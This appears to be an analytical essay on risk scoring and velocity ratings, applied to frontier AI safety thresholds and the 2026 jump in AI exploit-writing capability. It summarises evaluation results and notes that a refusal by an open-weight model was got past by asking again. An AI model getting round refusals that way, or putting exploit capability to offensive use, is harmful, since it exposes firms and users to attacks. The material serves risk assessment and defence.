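Here the margin is 5 × (2 + 4) = 30 points, so the alarm is set at 50. In the worst case, a model reaches 50 the day after a test. It scores 60 on the next test, work on the safeguards begins, and they are ready four months later, just as the score reaches 80.

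Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same parts without the arithmetic. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a critical level. "Alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer, it may test more often or move the alert threshold.

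Testing more often has a limited effect, though. If scores in the example start rising by 10 points a month, the developer needs a margin of 60 points. With the alarm still at 50 and tests every two months, the safeguards could be three months late. Monthly tests would cut the delay to two months. Even daily tests would leave the safeguards about a month late, because scores would rise from 50 to 80 in three months and the safeguards take four.

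Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's changelog records that in 2024 it changed the trigger for a full assessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six months, or a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. The three-month schedule had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise figure. Its current policy commits it to risk reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

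A developer with safeguards ready needs a margin only to cover the gap between tests, or 10 points in the original example. But Google DeepMind says it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the capability level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Anthropic has found lists of specific controls for future levels "overly rigid". Both have reasons to stay flexible, but each decision they postpone adds to the response time.

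Google DeepMind considers speed when it decides how strong safeguards should be. For harmful manipulation, its framework gives the "lower velocity of harm" as one reason against costly extra protection for the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it. This is closer to COSO's second look than to a velocity score, because Google DeepMind uses speed to adjust a decision it has already based on other criteria.

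#### When a model skips a level

The calculation assumes that scores rise smoothly, but a new model can score much higher than the last one. Suppose the developer's best model scores 45 and its next one scores 90. If a second, stricter threshold is at 85, the new model crosses the alarm level and both thresholds at once.

Tests during training might catch such a jump partway. The EU's code requires lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, which developers can define by measures such as the amount of computing used in training. If those tests miss the jump, the developer gets no warning and the stricter rule applies immediately. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would halt further development if a model went straight to Critical, and safeguards built for High wouldn't be enough to restart it.

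A threshold can still gain time after a jump, because the developer can keep the model to itself for the four months it needs. This is an advantage over a risk register, where a late change from 2 to 4 delays nothing. But the developer is the one who loses by waiting, and the delay doesn't bind anyone else. In our firm's timeline, the March developer restricted its model, but criminals got an equivalent in December because somebody else released one.

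Developers have also left themselves alternatives to waiting. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if Anthropic couldn't immediately implement the safeguards a model required, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. Someone then has to decide quickly what level of risk is acceptable, and fixing the rules in advance was supposed to avoid such hurried decisions.

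A large jump in capability can also take a model to the top of the scale. OpenAI's cyber tiers stop at 3, so if a model reached Tier 3, OpenAI would have to define a fourth to satisfy the EU's code, which requires a tier that has not yet been reached.

### Capability and risk

Critics object that thresholds measure capability, while risk also depends on who can use a model, how many of them want to attack, and how well their targets are defended. Two models may both score 82 in the example above. If anyone can download the first and only 50 vetted companies can use the second, the first is far more dangerous, but both exceed the same threshold.

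For the same reason, a threshold doesn't show how much a safeguard helps. The developer tests what the model can do without its safeguards, so the score stays at 82 whether its filters stop 50% of harmful requests or 99%. A developer also can't use thresholds to divide a budget. If its model is High for both cyber and biology, the labels don't show where the next $10 million would prevent more harm. Our firm's quantitative register could at least estimate the yearly saving from new software.

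The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for developers, agrees that risk thresholds measure risk more directly than capability thresholds do. But it considers them hard to implement reliably because estimates of future risk are complex and uncertain. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since capabilities are a better guide to risk than computing power and are easier to measure than risk itself.

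Developers can also reply that the threshold is only the first step. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what rival models can already do, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It may therefore decide differently about a release to vetted users than about an open release.

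Capability thresholds are a good way to decide when to act, but they help less with deciding how much to do. A developer can test this month whether its model finds zero-day flaws, but may need years of incidents to learn how much damage such models cause. Developers keep uncertain estimates of harm out of the trigger, but still rely on them to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Developers could quantify that judgment with the models that Murray and colleagues built, and the EU's code already lets them include risk estimates in their tiers. Without numbers, they can't compare how much risk a dollar would reduce in cyber and in biology.

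A threshold also provides extra time only if the developer respects it. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to specified protections whatever its competitors did. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

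### Buying time by slowing down

Developers can also try to gain response time by delaying the capability. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such delays. They warned that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In November, Anthropic did so anyway, on a small scale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining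 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes legally requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

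In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate what these measures gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that developers maintain the waits the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
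| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay gains only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) got broadly similar results for the waiting periods, with superintelligence arriving 37 days later under a 14-day wait and 126 days later under a 60-day one. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

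Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. They disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Anthropic's security team gets at least six extra weeks before training starts on the model it has to protect, which is a large gain if its safeguards were six weeks behind. For everyone outside the company, dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later, and our firm needs four months to replace its software.

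Lifland also disputes the threshold approach, at least as a way to slow AI down. Amodei favours blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects any authority to block particular models to lead to contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment. He still wants governments to have that authority, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

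## Does a velocity score add information?

A velocity rating often repeats information from the likelihood and impact ratings. Supporters want a risk register to include velocity because they say the other two ratings leave out urgency. But whether a few extra weeks help depends on how quickly defenders can respond, and a velocity rating usually doesn't account for response time.

### Which length of time?

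*Risk Velocity*, an article by the risk management company Protecht, compares two risks that a matrix would rank equally because both are unlikely and catastrophic. In one, a radio host attacks a company on air and ruins its reputation. In the other, customers change their habits and sales fall. The broadcast does its damage much faster.

Protecht distinguishes two durations. Time to cause runs from today until something triggers the risk, and time to impact runs from that trigger until the company feels the damage. Parkin (2022), in *Risk and control velocity*, a master's research report from New Zealand, found no agreed definition of risk velocity and uses four durations. Three of these are time to impact, which ends when the event happens; "time to outcome", which runs from the event to each consequence; and "time to recover", which lasts until operations are back to normal.

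Practice varies too. *Survey of Risk Assessment Practices* (Hancock, 2015) covers companies that advise a risk management centre at North Carolina State University. After likelihood and impact, these companies most often rated their risks on velocity and preparedness. Hancock defines velocity as how quickly the event will occur, which is closer to time to cause than to COSO's speed of onset.

The same attack can therefore get very different ratings. In the remote-access example, someone releases the dangerous model on 1 December, a gang breaks in two weeks later, and the files are useless after six hours. Suppose an assessor foresaw these dates in January, when the entry had a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, and rated the attack on COSO's speed scale under each definition.

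| What the assessor measures | Length | Velocity rating | L × I × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to its first effects (COSO) | 6 hours | 5 | 40 |
| From the model's release to the damage (Protecht) | 2 weeks | 4 | 32 |
| From the review to the break-in (Hancock) | 11½ months | 2 | 16 |

#### Time to cause is already in the likelihood

Protecht points out that the probability of an event in the next year already includes the time to cause. If a risk has a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that it happens within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), and the average wait is 1/*r* years. For the cable cut, *r* is 1/40, so the chance is about 2.5% in the next year and the average wait is 40 years. A rating for the wait would give the same information as the likelihood rating, and multiplying the two would count likelihood twice.

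A frequency may not show when a loss will occur if the rate isn't constant. Suppose a supplier's contract ends in 18 months and the supplier has said it won't renew. Probabilities of 0% for this year and close to 100% for next year show the timing of the loss, which "once in three years" doesn't. The firm needs a separate time-to-cause rating only if its likelihood estimate leaves out the dates.

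#### How fast the likelihood is changing

None of these durations measures how fast the likelihood is changing, so the remote-access break-in keeps the same COSO velocity when its likelihood jumps.

Some companies in Hancock's survey use a separate rating, called trajectory or future trend, for how they expect a risk to change. This suits AI capability risks better, but a rating of "rising" could mean a jump next month or a slow increase over five years.

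Parkin's "control velocity", which describes how long a safeguard lasts before it fails, also comes closer. Our firm had in effect been relying on a shortage of skilled attackers, which the new model ended. To use Parkin's idea, the firm would have to list the shortage as a safeguard and forecast when it would end.

Antoniadis tries to represent change over time mathematically by treating a risk as an arrow that grows as time passes. In one example, a risk has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3 on both schedule and cost. When the time doubles from 1 to 2, the ratings become 4, 6 and 6. But the rate of growth in this example comes from the ratings. If a firm treated every risk this way, all the ratings would double together and the risks would stay in the same order. The firm would still have to find out which likelihoods were rising fastest.

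### COSO's twelve risks in four orders

The choice of formula can matter as much as the ratings. The table ranks the twelve risks in Curtis and Carey's worked example by the basic score and by the three formulas that include velocity, using the same ratings for likelihood, impact and speed each time.

| Risk | Speed rating | L × I | (L × I) + V | (L + V) × I | L × I × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
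| Copper price rise | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work stoppage | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain disruption | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| New local competitors | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| New substitute products | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Breach of US foreign bribery law | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Supplier consolidation | 1 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Tighter emission standards | 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Economic downturn | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
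| Customer preference shift | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Cost of capital rise | 3 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Exchange-rate fluctuations | 4 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Exchange-rate fluctuations rise from twelfth place to eleventh, sixth or fifth, and new local competitors fall from fourth to fifth, eighth or ninth. The estimated frequency and cost of each risk stay the same.

Adding velocity at the end changes the order least, because it can separate two risks by only four points, while the basic scores run from about 11 to 20. In (L + V) × I, a point of speed counts as much as a point of likelihood. An instantaneous event that happens less than once in 100 years gets 1 + 5 = 6 before multiplication by impact. An event that happens at least every other year but takes more than a year to hurt the company also gets 6 (5 + 1), though it is at least 50 times as frequent. Antoniadis, who supports using velocity,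 calls this addition a "category error" because it sums different kinds of quantity.

Multiplying all three ratings gives speed even more influence. A risk with the slowest onset scores at most 25, even if its likelihood and impact are both 5, while an instantaneous risk with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3 scores 30.

Velocity can change which risks make the list, as well as their order. A risk with 2.5 for both likelihood and impact has a basic score of about 6, far below any of the twelve risks on the list. With a speed of 5, its L × I × V score is 31, which would put it above six of them. The exact order of the twelve arguably doesn't matter, since they all go to the board anyway. Many practitioners told Hancock that they mainly want to identify the top 8 to 15 risks, not argue about fourth and fifth place.

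One consumer goods company in Hancock's survey averages likelihood and impact, subtracts a rating for the effectiveness of its response, and adds velocity. It rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and velocity from 1 to 3. Because likelihood is averaged with impact, raising either likelihood or velocity from lowest to highest adds two points to the score. The company may not have intended to give them equal weight.

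### Ties and double counting

COSO's top velocity score, 5, covers everything from an instant to about a day. The cable cut stops the firm's systems immediately and the ransomware takes six hours, but both score 5. An employee can also send money to a fraudster in minutes, so most entries on a list of cyber risks would get the same score.

If every entry has a velocity of 5, L × I × V and (L × I) + V leave the order unchanged, so the velocity score adds nothing. The formula (L + V) × I can still reorder the list. Suppose a minor invoice fraud has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2, while the January break-in has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4. The basic score puts the fraud ahead, by 10 to 8. With a velocity of 5 for both, (L + V) × I puts the break-in ahead, by 28 to 20. The order changes because adding 5 to both likelihoods makes them proportionally closer, which gives the difference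 in impact more influence on the ranking.

Double counting is harder to notice. Protecht observes that assessors often give fast risks a higher impact rating without being asked, because there is less time to limit the damage. Wolters Kluwer says the easiest way to use velocity is to include it in the impact score. An organisation that then multiplies that score by velocity counts speed twice.

*Missing aspects of the risk* (Baloglu and Cakali, 2022) gives an example of how this could happen. An imaginary summer hotel learns of turmoil in a neighbouring country and expects guests from there to cancel. It rates likelihood at 5 and impact at 3, for a score of 15. The turmoil looks likely to last, which raises the impact to 4. The news also arrives in May, just before the season, which raises the impact to 5 and the score to 25.

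Baloglu and Cakali also suggest multiplying likelihood and impact by separate factors for speed and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 2. If these factors together double the original 15, the score is 30, but if the hotel applied them to the 25 by mistake, it would get 50. Another problem with the scale is that a speed factor of 0 would give a slow but certain and ruinous risk a score of zero.

An impact rating can also reflect speed, because it may count only the damage done within a set period. Logan, Aven and colleagues argue in *The role of time in risk and risk analysis* that a description of risk should state two periods: how long the analyst watches for events, and how long after each event the analyst counts its consequences. In their example, the count of excess deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 is 534 over one month and 1,654 over six months. A firm that counts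 only the first month of damage already gives fast risks more weight than slow ones, even without a velocity score.

### What speed is worth

The loss from a fast-onset risk depends on how long defenders take to respond. Suppose a new AI model causes an extra loss of *x* a month. Defenders need *R* months to put a safeguard in place, and the safeguard then removes a share *e* of that extra loss. The calculation covers *H* months, starting when defenders learn of the model.

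If attackers can use the model immediately, defenders bear the full extra loss for *R* months, or *xR*. For the remaining *H* − *R* months, they bear the share that the safeguard doesn't remove. Together that is:

*Extra loss = x[R + (1 − e)(H − R)]*

In this illustrative example, about 160 firms like ours all run the same remote-access software. The release raises each firm's yearly probability of a break-in from 1.5% to 12%, and a break-in costs $5.9 million on average. The firms' combined extra loss is about $100 million a year, or $8.33 million a month. The safeguard removes 80% of this loss, and the calculation covers 12 months.

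With a response time of one month, the extra loss is $8.33 million × (1 + 0.2 × 11), or about $27 million. The table also shows what happens if attackers can't use an equally capable model for the first five months.

| Response time | Attackers have access immediately | Attackers have access after five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $27m | $12m |
| 6 months | $60m | $18m |
| 12 months | $100m | $58m |

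For the second column, losses start only in month six. With a diffusion lag of *D* months, the general formula is:

*Extra loss = x[max(R − D, 0) + (1 − e)(H − max(R, D))]*

Losses are the same $12 million for any response time up to five months, because the safeguard is ready before the attacks begin. If the firms heard about the model only when the attacks started, a four-month response would mean four months of full losses and three months of reduced losses, or about $38 million in total.

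Neither formula includes COSO's velocity. It can be added as a delay between each break-in and its damage, if the safeguard also stops attacks already under way. With a six-month response and immediate access, a six-hour delay lowers the $60 million by only about $70,000. A three-week delay, which would reduce the velocity rating from 5 to 4, lowers it by about $6 million. Cutting the response time from six months to one saves $33 million but doesn't change the velocity rating.

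Speed measured in hours matters more when staff can stop an attack partway through. Suppose the gang's program encrypts files at a steady rate for six hours and would cost one firm $6 million if it finished. Staff who disconnect the network after one hour limit the loss to about $1 million. If the program finished in three minutes, they would save nothing. An assessor who calculates the loss this way has already accounted for speed in the impact rating.

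Osundahunsi's urgency score divides the basic score by the days until impact, so it ignores how long the fix will take. Suppose two risks both have a basic score of 36. The first will strike in 30 days and takes five days to fix, while the second will strike in 60 days and takes 90 days to fix. Their urgency scores are 1.2 and 0.6, so the first ranks higher. But the firm could wait 25 days to start on the first and still finish on time, while it should have started on the second 30 days ago.

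Some writers on velocity compare a risk's speed with the speed of the response. Baloglu and Cakali cite a 2009 article by Davis and Lukomnik that defines agility as the speed of response divided by the velocity of the risk.

The choice of *H* can also change which safeguard looks better, as Logan and colleagues warn in general terms. Suppose the 160 firms can either install a filter within one month, which removes half the extra loss, or replace the software within six months, which removes 90%. If attackers have immediate access, the extra losses are as follows.

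| Period covered | Filter | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $29m | $50m |
| 24 months | $104m | $65m |

The filter looks better over six months because the replacement has only just been finished by then, but over two years the replacement has much longer to prevent losses. The firms could do both, but a velocity rating of 5 would suggest only that they should act quickly.

### Speed as a guide to the response

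Many supporters of velocity don't want it in the formula. In COSO's guidance, Curtis and Carey say that knowing the speed of onset is "useful when developing risk response plans". Protecht shows speed by the size of a dot on the matrix and uses it to choose controls. The company needs a crisis plan it can start immediately for the broadcast, and indicators that reveal the change in customer habits early enough to prevent or slow the damage. Despite their formula, Baloglu and Cakali also say that speed and duration are valuable because of their effect on responses. In their example, a hotel with four months' notice could change its contracts or buy insurance, while a hotel with only a few weeks has to offer last-minute discounts.

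This is a good use of velocity, and the objections to the formulas don't affect it. A firm can learn from the six hours that nobody will have time to write a plan during the attack, so it needs backups and a tested way to disconnect the network ready beforehand.

But velocity can't correct the ranking if it is kept out of the score. Likelihood and impact still determine the order, with the errors that two-factor scores produce, and the January break-in moves up only when somebody raises its likelihood rating.

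According to Baloglu and Cakali, COSO's 2017 framework gives priority to the faster of two equally severe risks. This rule keeps speed from outweighing a large difference in expected loss, but it can still give the wrong answer. For example, the bribery breach and the substitute products nearly tie on the basic score. Putting the breach first makes sense if the company can respond equally quickly to both. But if better compliance checks take three months and a competing product takes three years, the company may need to start on the product first, even though substitutes are the slower risk.

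A register could avoid this mistake by recording the expected warning time and the response time in months, and marking every entry where the response time is longer. Georgetown University's second measure, the time available to react, covers only the first of these. The marks would show which work is urgent, but the firm would still need a loss estimate to decide which work is worth paying for.

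No academic study appears to have tested whether velocity ratings predict losses or improve decisions. Baloglu and Cakali reviewed the literature and found very few studies of risk speed, most of which they didn't consider academic in structure or scope. Parkin also found little peer-reviewed work. Parkin's report applies its definitions to four cases, including a volcanic eruption and old books that contain arsenic, but doesn't test them in the field. Researchers could test velocity ratings directly by checking whether those in old risk registers helped to predict later losses, after controlling for likelihood and impact.

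The closest quantitative work is *A new dimension to Risk Assessment* (Ruiz Chaparro, 2014), a master's thesis in mathematical statistics. The thesis estimates two probability distributions for each type of risk, one for the loss from a single event and one for the number of events over the next three years. It combines them to get the total loss over different periods, then calculates one velocity-adjusted figure for ranking. Unlike a 1-to-5 velocity score, this figure is based on probabilities and losses. For an AI capability risk, however, the firm would still have to estimate when during those three years the frequency of attacks will jump.

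## Would the scores have caught the 2026 jump in cyber capability?

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The dates and test results are public, so anyone can score the risk as it looked before and after the announcement.

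An attacker has to find a software flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't, such as run the attacker's commands. In March, AI could already help a great deal with finding flaws, but attackers still needed rare skills to exploit them.

### Before and after

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests. One tested whether models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that a later version had already fixed. Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6, which produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

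In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two harder benchmarks led by university researchers.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of open-source programs | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
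| ExploitBench: flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that let the model run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

Anthropic ran these trials itself and has a commercial interest in making its product look impressive, but the academics who built ExploitBench checked the results on that benchmark.

The tests are also relevant to low-skilled attackers. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Engineers at an AI company are more capable than most petty criminals, but they lacked the security skill that used to limit who could develop such an exploit.

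Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A firm that watched only for models built for hacking would have had no warning. Other developers may get the same result by improving their models' coding.

### How far off the trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring the cyber time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, using an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated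 break or the start of a faster trend.

The horizon had clearly grown, but AISI's tasks were also becoming too easy to measure by how much. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a fairly low limit on how much text it could process.

Tests on simulated company networks gave a clearer comparison. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in the first round, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

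AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second network, which had defeated every previous model, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this second test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model's name hadn't changed between the two rounds, so a firm that rescored its risks only when a developer announced a new model would have missed the second improvement.

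Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending that trend would have expected a model this capable around November 2026, but it came in April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend.

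Seven months looks small next to a rise from 2 exploits to 181 because the index averages over many skills, some of which had been improving steadily, while the Firefox test isolates one that had been almost absent. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. An entry for "AI finds flaws in our software" would therefore have needed a smaller change in April than one for "AI writes exploits".

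### The same risk scored twice

Suppose a firm lists the risk that a low-skilled attacker gets working exploits from AI and uses them against the firm within the next 12 months. The ratings below are illustrative judgements on COSO's scales, using the probability column for likelihood.

In March, an assessor who relied on Anthropic's statement would put the chance under 10%, which scores 1. Impact scores 4 if the firm counts a serious break-in as major. Speed of onset scores 5 because an exploit can take effect within minutes.

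The April rating depends on how the assessor treats access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix important software first. An assessor who considers only what criminals can use today would leave the likelihood at 1, while one who expects similar models to spread within the year might choose 4 (65% to 90%).

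| | March | April, counting only today's access | April, expecting the capability to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (L) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Impact (I) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed of onset (V) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| L × I | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| (L × I) + V | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| (L + V) × I | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| L × I × V | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Only the likelihood rating changes, and only if the assessor looks ahead. That change raises the basic score from low to high on Lancaster's bands. Velocity stays at its maximum in every column because Mythos Preview changed who could write an exploit, not how fast an exploit works.

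Adding velocity also makes the jump look smaller. The basic score quadruples, but (L × I) + V grows 2.3-fold and (L + V) × I only 1.5-fold, because both add the same velocity score of 5 before and after the jump. The AI entry still ranks below the severed fibre-optic cable in March and above it in April under all four formulas, which give the cable scores of 12, 17, 32 and 60.

The March rating was arguably a bad forecast rather than a fault of the scale. AISI's February estimate already pointed to fast growth, and an assessor who took it seriously might have rated the likelihood 2 or 3. A 3 would have given a basic score of 12, which is in Lancaster's high range. But the assessor would have got that warning from the trend data, and would have had to use judgement to turn it into a rating.

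### What a yearly review misses

Even without a sudden break, capability grows a lot between reviews. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months.

| Time between reviews | Growth at an 8-month doubling | Growth at a 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
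| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After a year of growth, that would rise to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 at the faster one. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since AISI stresses that its fitted curve is neither a forecast nor a law.

A firm that reviewed its register on 1 January 2026 would have used the 8-month estimate, if it used one at all. AISI revised the estimate a month later, and Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, but the firm's next yearly review would be in January 2027. Quarterly reviews help with steady growth, but a firm that reviewed its register on 1 April would have scored the risk six days before the announcement and not again until July.

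If a firm had rescored its risks whenever a developer announced a model or AISI published a result, in line with COSO's advice on dynamic risks, it would have had warning in April before most attackers could get the capability. Anthropic published its results on the day it announced the model, when access was still restricted.

### Planning by the open-weight lag

How long the warning lasts depends on the diffusion lag, and AISI has measured an important part of it. Anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models, so criminals can use them without a developer watching. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers control access.

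The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On individual cyber tasks it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of January to September 2025.

Safeguards were barely an obstacle. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

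Defenders can use this lag to plan. If an open model matched Mythos Preview after 4 to 7 months, criminals would get one between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Our firm needs four months to replace its remote-access software, so whether it finishes before then depends on when it starts.

| Work starts | Replacement ready | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, on the announcement | 7 August | Just in time | 3 months early |
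| 1 July, at the next quarterly review | 1 November | Nearly 3 months late | 6 days early |
| 1 January 2027, at the next yearly review | 1 May 2027 | Nearly 9 months late | Nearly 6 months late |

The planning figure has a serious weakness because the model GLM-5.2 caught up with, Opus 4.6, could barely write exploits. AISI warns that this result can't be used to predict whether open models will match April's jump. The lag could be longer for an ability that appeared so abruptly. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models with this level of ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of late May, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

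It could also be shorter for some attackers, who might steal a closed model or get around its safeguards. A careful firm would plan for the four-month end of the range, especially because the measured gap has been shrinking. Preparing too early means paying for the new software a few months sooner than necessary, while preparing too late leaves the firm exposed for those months.

### From exploits to losses

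More exploits don't necessarily lead to more damage. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Firefox exploits worked only on a version that users should already have replaced.

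SaferAI's ransomware model shows roughly how much the other stages of an attack matter. An exploit helps most with getting into a network and gaining higher privileges. If AI raised the success rates of those two stages from 60% and 70% to 100% and changed nothing else, the chance of completing an attack would rise from 6.4% to about 15%, a 2.4-fold increase, compared with a roughly 90-fold increase in Firefox exploits. Unskilled attackers start much lower, so their chances could grow more, and there could also be many more of them.

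#### Patching

Defenders used the model first. By 7 April, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, but software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Part of the delay came from Anthropic having human specialists check the most severe reports before sending them on. Anthropic planned to reveal each flaw within 135 days of reporting it. That is about four and a half months, close to the short end of the open-weight lag.

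Epoch AI then counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This count mostly measures defenders' work, and each flaw that an owner finds and fixes leaves one fewer for attackers. Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may be due to more spending on searches rather than a more capable model.

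Even when flaws are found this fast, each fix still has to reach the firms that run the software, and an attacker can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could turn such known but not yet widely patched flaws into exploits. Epoch AI concludes that if these capabilities became widely available, companies would need to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

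#### Incidents and warnings

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch didn't cause a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that the comparison rested partly on an early version of Mythos Preview and on tests too easy to separate the two models. That answers the claim about capability, but the absence of a catastrophe by June is still evidence about harm. This evidence covers only a couple of months and the weaker model.

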